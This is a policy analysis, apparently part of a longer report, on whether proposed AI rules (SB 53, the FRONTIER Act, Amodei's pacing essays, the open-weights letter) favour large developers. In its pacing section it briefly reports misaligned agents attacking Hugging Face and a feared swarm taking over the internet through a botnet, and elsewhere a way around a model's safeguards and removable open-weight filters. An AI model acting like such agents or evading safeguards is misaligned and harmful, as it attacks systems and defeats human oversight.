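Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the government from banning or limiting open weights on safety grounds. He found its defence of distillation, which means training on another model's output, surprising. That defence probably matters most to small developers, because distillation is a cheap way to catch up. Before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported a fear among open-model advocates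 that treating distillation as theft would in practice restrict even independently built models.

### Who signed, and when

Press reports give very different numbers of signatories because the list grew for at least ten days. Nvidia's copy from 24 July names 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that afternoon that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing.

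OpenAI signed the open-weight letter within a day, as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta warning about dangers* reported on Saturday 25 July. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) places Google's signature in the same weekend. Raymond's *OpenAIやGoogle、「オープンウェイトAI規制反対」の共同書簡に署名 Anthropicだけ参加見送り* (2026) reported about 50 signatories by Monday, including Musk's xAI. Willison counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 a day later. The later list includes EleutherAI and Lambert's Interconnects AI but not Anthropic.

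The signatures of OpenAI and Google are weak evidence of what the companies want. On 22 July, Axios had described OpenAI as aligned with Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, although an OpenAI spokesperson also said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026) reported that when the letter appeared, Altman said he was glad to see it and wanted America to win in both open and proprietary models. Fortune (2026) asked whether the companies' support was genuine. Its journalists had met OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on 23 July and found that he made clear he opposed a ban without quite saying so.

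The letter OpenAI signed does not commit anyone to release a model. It opposes "premature" restrictions, which leaves signatories free to support later ones, so OpenAI did not contradict the letter when it called for mandatory national safety rules in September.

### Why Anthropic did not sign

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identifies Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Critics suspected a commercial reason. The Next Web relays one critic's view that open weights compete with Anthropic's economic strategy. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, found the missing names far more interesting than the ones on the list. His company has released open models, so he also has a stake in the question.

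Amodei wrote in a statement for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His greatest worry was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than America and use them for military superiority or repression. He argued that a ban on open weights would not help with that, since the most dangerous model might be one a government kept secret.

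He was also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and misaligned models. Open weights may be riskier here because developers can hardly monitor or withdraw them. But he thought banning American businesses from running them would be useless, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. Such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, he wrote, "but that has never been my goal".

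Amodei asked for export controls on advanced chips, action against industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in some uses. He rejected two of its safety claims, arguing that open weights do not necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access might help attackers more than defenders. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence would take years.

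The company argued that a ban on Chinese models would be pointless in the same week that officials were considering one. A company seeking protection from cheap Chinese models would not have done that, so this answers the accusation fairly completely as far as bans are concerned.

His testing proposal deserves more suspicion, because a rule that treats open and closed models alike can still affect them unequally. Suppose two models would each help a user produce a dangerous virus in 30% of attempts, and the legal limit is 5%. The closed developer adds filters that reduce the rate to 1%, and its model passes. The open-weight developer's model is equally capable but fails, because users can delete its filters. If the closed developer's filters work, the different results reflect a real difference in danger, but the test also removes a competitor of the company that proposed it.

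Amodei responds that testing should settle whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open weights safer, and he supports exempting less capable models developed by start-ups and universities. Whether the proposal would entrench Anthropic depends mostly on who sets the pass mark and how. None of this applies to SB 53, which has no pass mark.

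### Do open weights serve incumbents too?

The companies behind the open letter include several of the richest in the world, and they have commercial reasons for their views. Axios observes that a company's business model helps predict its position on open weights, and Shepard (2026) points out that open-weight models could raise chip sales for firms such as Nvidia.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios that wider adoption of capable models, open or closed, increases demand for his company's chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Debut X Post Takes On Washington's Chinese AI*.

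Economists call two products *complements* if people use them together, as they do printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, people usually buy more of the other. If a company spends $1 million a year on a closed model at $10 per unit of use, and $3 of each $10 pays for Nvidia hardware, it buys 100,000 units and Nvidia receives $300,000. If the company switches to an open-weight model that costs $4 per unit, of which $3 still pays for hardware, the closed developer loses its customer, but the same budget buys 250,000 units and Nvidia receives $750,000.

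The gain depends on the customer using more AI. A company that still needs only 100,000 units spends $400,000, of which $300,000 goes to hardware, the same as before. Hardware spending could even fall, because the signatories recommend small, specialised models for routine tasks, and those need fewer chips. So Nvidia does have an interest in open weights, but that interest is less certain than critics assume, and Nvidia also profits from closed models.

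Microsoft has mixed interests because it rents out computers on which customers run open models, but those models also push down the prices of OpenAI, of which Microsoft owned about 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Meta has long gained from cheap models, though its leading model was closed by April 2026. Google and OpenAI signed despite selling mostly closed models, so business models do not predict every signature either.

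The test of capture applied to Anthropic and SB 53 requires evidence that a firm sought a policy, shaped it and gained an advantage over its rivals from it, and that the public lost. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta clearly sought freedom for open weights, since they published a letter asking for it. There is also fairly good evidence that they would gain an advantage over closed laboratories. Nvidia's gain would come more at the expense of its customers than of rival chip makers.

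It is harder to show that they shaped a policy. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported in August that the government had completed its voluntary framework for reviewing AI models, which apparently left out open-weight ones. This happened within weeks of the letter and matched what the signatories wanted. But the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and David Sacks had championed open weights before the letter existed. The timing would justify investigating whether corrosive capture occurred, but neither it nor Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is enough to conclude that it did.

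Whether the public loses is just as uncertain. If open models help defenders more than attackers and reduce prices, exempting them from review may be good policy even though Nvidia profits from it. But if Amodei is right about biology, the exemption covers the models that nobody can recall. The interests of each view's advocates don't establish which view is right.

Not every advocate stands to sell more chips. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a big problem for research, because scientists can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones. Academics therefore have their own interest in open models, but they are not incumbents protecting a market. As with the Baptists and the bootleggers, a coalition can include both sincere members and members who stand to profit.

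On disclosure, the signatories' record elsewhere is more informative than the letter. Meta and Google did not endorse SB 53, and lobbyists for those two companies, as well as for Microsoft and Amazon, reportedly pushed in 2025 for a moratorium on state AI laws. These companies had an interest in avoiding large-developer duties, which applied to them or might soon have. EleutherAI and most of the start-ups that signed faced no such duties, because the state laws exempt developers that never train a model above 10^26 FLOP.

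## Audits, embedded evaluators and agreed slowdowns

Disclosure laws that hardly burden small developers could still lead to rules that do. Some supporters of these laws have said they want further rules. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had pushed for transparency laws and similar measures partly to "tee up a fast reaction in the future". He added that the measures were not enough.

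Whether later rules would entrench large developers depends on what the rules could do to a competitor. A duty to publish can only cost a competitor money, whereas a power to block can keep its model off the market. The table ranks five instruments by their power to exclude a competitor, from least to most.

| Instrument | How it could keep an entrant out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
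| Publication | Cost of writing the reports | Law in California, and from 2027 in New York and Illinois |
| Audit of the developer's own commitments | Audit fees, or a shortage of auditors | Illinois from 2028; proposed in the FRONTIER Act |
| Judgement by a licensed assessor | An unfavourable opinion, or a long wait for one | Proposed in the FRONTIER Act for very large developers |
| Government power to block | A ban on releasing or training the model | Law in the EU; proposed in the FRONTIER Act |
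| Agreed limits on pace | Limits that stop a challenger from catching up | Proposed by Amodei; risky under antitrust law |

### Audits of a developer's own commitments

An auditor of this kind compares what a developer does with what it has promised. If the developer promised in its framework to test whether every model can help with biological weapons, the auditor looks for records of those tests. A developer that promised little can pass easily, even with a dangerous model. The audit therefore keeps an entrant out only if the entrant can't afford the fee or no auditor is available.

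The annual audits in Illinois' SB 315 and the federal FRONTIER Act are of this kind. Under the federal bill, the redacted audit report would also go to the Commerce Department, the US attorney general and any state attorney general who had opted in, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office.

Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year. The smallest company that Illinois covers has $500 million in revenue, so it would pay 0.4% of that. The smallest company in the federal bill's tier for large developers averages about $17 million in annual revenue, so it would pay 12%. But that company must also have spent $1 billion on AI development in three years, and the audit would add 0.6% to the yearly average of that spending.

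### Licensed assessors and the queue

The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations would judge the safeguards themselves and could see a very large developer's unredacted records at any time. The bill would require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, but could not itself block the model.

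This standard could favour incumbents if Congress extended it to smaller companies. Suppose two models are equally dangerous, but one has 100 million users and the other has 100,000. The popular model probably brings larger total benefits, but a single malicious user could cause a catastrophe with either. An assessor who added up the benefits would be more likely to approve the popular one.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the assessors and have 180 days to write the licensing and oversight rules. Those rules would have to settle most conflict-of-interest questions, such as whether an assessor may sell consulting services to a developer it assesses. The bill itself forbids assessors to misrepresent anything material in their reports. But developers would hire their own assessors, which would give assessors a reason not to upset them.

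The head of the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on the state of the assessor market and on whether assessors were independent of the AI industry. These reports could show that there were too few assessors or that the licensing rules were keeping new ones out, but the office could only make recommendations.

A shortage would matter most if developers had to wait for an assessment before releasing a model. Suppose there are four assessors, each able to carry out two reviews at a time, and a review takes three months. Together they can complete

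4 × 2 × (12 ÷ 3) = 32 reviews a year

Five incumbents submit six models each over a year, and entrants submit ten in total, so there are 40 requests. The assessors can start eight reviews every three months, or 32 a year, so eight models are still waiting when the year ends. The next developer to apply waits three months for its review to begin and another three for the result. If it spends $10 million a month on staff and chips over those six months, the delay costs $60 million, twelve times the $5 million compliance cost assumed earlier.

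The entrants would wait far longer if the assessors served their regular customers first. The incumbents' 30 reviews would leave capacity for only two of the entrants' ten models. Eight would still be waiting after a year, and at two reviews a year, a new applicant would then wait four years. A fifth assessor would raise capacity to 40 reviews and stop the queue from growing.

Sacks had something like this in mind when he warned of a "DMV for AI" in August 2026. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, quotes him attacking a plan for a body like FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. He thought the proposed body's private status disguised a new government regulator that would test and approve models before release.

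Neither Illinois' law nor the FRONTIER Act creates a queue of this kind. The bill would have assessors monitor a very large developer continuously, and its models would not have to wait for their approval. A shortage of assessors would still raise their fees, as happened with auditors after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The bill lets assessors subcontract specialised work, which might ease the shortage a little.

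### The power to block

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could stop a developer from training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. A provisional order from the Secretary of Commerce would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Together, the two orders could keep a model off the market for 135 days. OpenAI could sell its other models during that time, but a start-up with one model and four months of cash would probably fail.

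Developers could challenge an order at a fast-track hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it, and then in court. But the power would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

Exemptions for small companies are easiest to defend in disclosure laws and hardest to defend in laws that block the release of models. Outsiders lose some information if a small company is excused from writing a safety report, but letting that company release a model that could kill thousands of people would defeat the purpose of the law. The revenue thresholds that protect start-ups now may therefore not survive in later laws, which is a serious reason to worry about what follows disclosure.

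The government has already acted against an incumbent's model without any such law. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable, a version of its Mythos model with strict safeguards. A few days later, according to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Trump administration officials learned of a way around some of the safeguards and demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model. It was unclear which officials had acted, how serious the flaw was or how precisely they had explained their concern to the company.

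The Fable dispute shows that Anthropic could be harmed by a power to block models. It also suggests that a formal procedure might protect developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only by using the act's emergency orders. A written procedure would probably help small companies without connections in Washington the most.

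Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked in the autumn, gave officials less power than the FRONTIER Act. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the Commerce Department would rely on an independent evaluator's assessment to ask a court to block a dangerous model (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Charlie Bullock, a researcher on AI law, judged Anthropic's leaked draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns but better on auditors' access to information. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) and concludes that Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. If he is right, the company is behaving like an incumbent that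 wants a weak regulator rather than a strong one that would keep out competitors.

### Amodei's two essays on pacing

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he did not explain how he reached this forecast.

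He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI promised the same within a day. Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

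At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible federal law based on five principles. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the second of them hostile to him, summarise the details:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents publicly.
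- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test models. The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them. They could come from the government or from licensed private organisations.
- **A speed limit.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones.
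- **Pacing.** An agency would set safety and security standards for particular levels of capability, and could block a model that reached a level without meeting them.

These principles go far beyond disclosure, and two of them include a power to block. Predictions in 2025 that Anthropic would ask for more than SB 53 were correct.

Amodei's position on preemption is less consistent. In passages of the November essay quoted in thezvi, he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Yet Anthropic's leaked draft would have displaced more state law than the FRONTIER Act. Cimino defended national standards for publishing test results and reporting incidents, but promised to revise the draft so that states clearly kept a role in other areas, such as standards for independent evaluators. The essay may reflect a real change of mind, or the criticism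 may have made strong preemption too hard to defend.

Amodei wrote that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. A company that wanted regulation mainly as a shield would have asked to be exempt from liability if it complied. Amodei's position also addresses a complaint by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, who wrote in Townhall that the September essay ignored liability. Erickson argued that large companies can easily absorb the cost of audits, whereas the cost of liability grows with the harm their products do.

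### Would the proposals reach small developers?

In the November essay, Amodei replied to the accusation of entrenchment by writing that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Hot Air reproduces a critic's objection that Anthropic's draft bill defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 FLOP, which is a tenth of the threshold in the state laws and, by the critic's estimate, a hundredth of what current frontier models use.

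A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover many more developers if it were the only condition. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework Anthropic published in June covered developers above that threshold only if they also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the draft bill kept this second condition, it would exempt almost every start-up.

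Anthropic's framework would not exempt all challengers. Suppose a laboratory with no revenue spends $1.2 billion a year of its investors' money and trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It has no duties as a frontier developer under the state laws and would have none under the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's framework, it would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. A challenger this well funded could take customers from Anthropic. It could probably afford the reports, but a government power to block its model would be a greater threat.

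Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that aiming rules only at frontier laboratories doesn't solve the problem. He says the laboratories can afford so many lawyers that they will write the rules and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei explains how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could shut it down. Both points matter to start-ups because they might one day have to meet standards written around the incumbents' methods.

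The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* suggests that open-source models are the real target and says that the September essay does not mention them. Amodei discussed them at length in July, when he opposed a ban on open weights and proposed the same mandatory tests for open and closed models. Under his November principles, the greatest risk for an open-weight developer would again be a standard that only a closed model's filters could meet.

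### Sacks's reply and the evaluators' independence

Sacks replied to the September essay the next day on X. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes the post. He described OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly at the frontier and told them to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were so frightening. He wrote that they did not need the government's permission, or a suspension of antitrust law so they could "form a cartel". He also saw no need for their preferred evaluators to police competitors behind the frontier.

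Anthropic slowed down on its own, at least a little. Amodei announced in November that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. It had also begun waiting 14 days before using new frontier models in research on their successors, except for safety work. He called the six-week delay very substantial because American laboratories are seldom more than a few months apart. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the original schedule was realistic, and one critic on X suggested that Anthropic had simply missed it.

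A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to want the same restrictions on its competitors. Il Foglio calls this a classic case of raising rivals' costs, because a restriction Anthropic imposes on itself gives it an advantage only if the state imposes it on others. But Anthropic's main rivals here are Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, not new entrants. The same restriction might also make everyone safer.

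Sacks's charge that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" requires evidence of specific ties. The American Conservative reports that METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of Dario Amodei.

The family tie is real and has been public since at least 2017, when Open Philanthropy disclosed the couple's engagement while making a grant to OpenAI, where Dario Amodei then worked. However, The American Conservative doesn't give the date or amount of any grant to METR. Without those details, readers can't tell whether any such grant is large and recent enough to be a good reason to want a second evaluator, or so small and old that it gives little reason to distrust METR today.

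METR says it takes no money from AI companies, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face investigation. It has also publicly criticised a developer's safety work. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method behind a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low.

Erickson makes a broader argument that Anthropic's owners also fund the movement demanding that the government regulate it. He names two investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, and says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first major funding round, but Anthropic's May 2021 announcement named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as one of several others. The mistake doesn't change much, since both men invested in Anthropic and have funded work on AI safety. But they might have done both because they were worried about AI, so the investments don't show that they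 fund safety groups to protect Anthropic.

Direct payment is a clearer conflict of interest than any of these ties. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, Accenture could lose about $200 million a year by annoying its client. A law requiring developers to buy evaluation on that scale would also create a large barrier to entry. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 40% of it on evaluation, more each year than the $139 million training run in the earlier example. No law or bill requires anything close to this, and the contract may cover much more than a law would.

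Evaluators employed by the government, an option Amodei's November essay allows, would depend less on the companies. They would still need the same access, though, and thezvi reports that companies have withheld some of what employees can see from evaluators to protect their intellectual property. Such access might be even riskier for an entrant, since a start-up whose only advantage is a new training method could lose that advantage if an evaluator later worked at a competitor.

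### When rivals may agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts use two tests. They condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, regardless of any benefits. They judge others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

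A promise among AI companies to slow down could count as an agreement to restrict output, which courts may condemn outright. A safety motive would probably not save it. In a 1978 case that the firm cites, the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

Other kinds of cooperation carry less risk:

| What the companies do | Legal position |
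|---|---|
| Each decides alone to delay a model | No agreement, so Section 1 does not apply |
| They share safety research but set their own schedules | Usually the rule of reason; a federal law on joint research gives partial protection |
| They agree on a limit that none may exceed | Serious risk that a court condemns it outright |
| They ask Congress together for a legal limit | Courts generally protect joint lobbying, even if the law would hurt competitors |

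Antitrust law therefore does little to prevent regulatory capture. It might stop OpenAI and Anthropic from agreeing to slow down, but not from campaigning for a law that would slow every developer.

Sacks's own advice has the same problem. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it", and told them they didn't need the government's help. Each company may decide alone not to build it, but an agreement between them could be unlawful without that help.

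Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies have certain conversations about safety. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether the waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

An agreed slowdown could help or harm entrants, depending on whom it binds. Suppose a challenger is four months behind the leaders, and the leaders agree to advance at half their usual speed. If the challenger continues at full speed, it closes the gap by half a month every month and catches up in eight months. If everyone has to slow down equally, it stays behind for as long as the limit lasts.

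The American Conservative argues that pacing would let unprofitable companies cut their spending without fear that more ambitious competitors would overtake them. That is true only if the competitors must slow down too, so Sacks's most important objection is the one about policing companies behind the frontier. Amodei prefers to limit companies based on their models' capabilities rather than cap computation, so a challenger could advance freely until its model became capable enough for the standards to apply. The leaders would reach each level first. A fixed cap on how fast any company may improve would be much worse for challengers.

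The American Conservative also compares the evaluators with the published rates that railway cartels wanted in the nineteenth century. Publishing rates exposed any railway that secretly offered discounts, which made it harder to cheat on the cartel. Evaluators inside every laboratory could similarly confirm that nobody was training faster than agreed, which would be equally useful whether the agreement protected the public or the developers' profits. SB 53's public documents would help a cartel very little, because developers do not have to publish their training schedules.

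### Congress after the November elections

Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act or any other law on frontier model safety by the start of December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill the old one has not passed.

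Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors, was reworking the bill. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand safety incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

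Even with a Democratic majority, the bill would need at least four Republican votes in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. That means at least 11 Republican senators and, in the House, 31 votes beyond those of the 259 Democrats. Obernolte's support therefore still matters.

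The change to preemption would remove the original bill's largest benefit to large developers, because states could still add stricter duties on top of the federal ones. Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments, so some states may act before Congress does.

Some business leaders and lawmakers, as well as AI companies, want heavier rules. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and permanently ban superintelligence, which would affect the leading developers first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Casar's view that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal.

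### Has disclosure led to heavier rules?

Heavier duties have followed the first disclosure law, but most of them are still proposals.

| Measure | Status | Heaviest duty | Size condition for that duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Vetoed | Prevent critical harm | More than $100 million to train the model |
| SB 53, 2025 | In force | Publish a framework and follow it | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
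| SB 315, July 2026 | Enacted | Annual audit | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Proposed | Outside testing, with a power to block | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion in yearly research spending |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Proposed | Emergency orders | None |

People were calling for strict rules before any disclosure law existed, so the order of events does not fit a simple slide from disclosure to stricter regulation. Altman proposed licensing in 2023, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 a year before SB 53. Legislators turned to disclosure after the governor vetoed SB 1047, the heavier bill. Those who wanted strict rules would probably have kept asking for them without a disclosure law.

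Events also explain much of the change since summer 2026. In June, Amodei cited Mythos Preview when he asked for mandatory testing, and in September he cited the Hugging Face breach when he called for pacing. The breach became public because the victim announced it, not because a law required a report. Nobody seems to have traced a proposal for heavier rules to a report filed under SB 53.

Disclosure laws could still make heavier rules easier to adopt. A legislature that wants audits can require auditors to check the framework that developers must already publish, which is roughly what Illinois did. New York's law created an office that can write further reporting rules, and expanding an office that already has staff and a budget is easier than creating one. Both routes are plausible, and the Illinois audit requirement is the clearest example so far.

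In enacted state laws, the thresholds have moved only in favour of small developers. New York replaced its spending test with the $500 million revenue test, and Illinois used the same figure for its audit requirement. Proposals have moved in the other direction. The FRONTIER Act sets a lower revenue threshold for large developers, though it adds a spending condition, and Anthropic's framework lowers the computation threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

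Some opponents of the FRONTIER Act feared that a regulator hostile to open source could move the bill's thresholds, as Mowshowitz discusses in *AI #179 Part 2* (thezvi). The bill would not let officials lower them, but its emergency orders would cover every frontier developer anyway.
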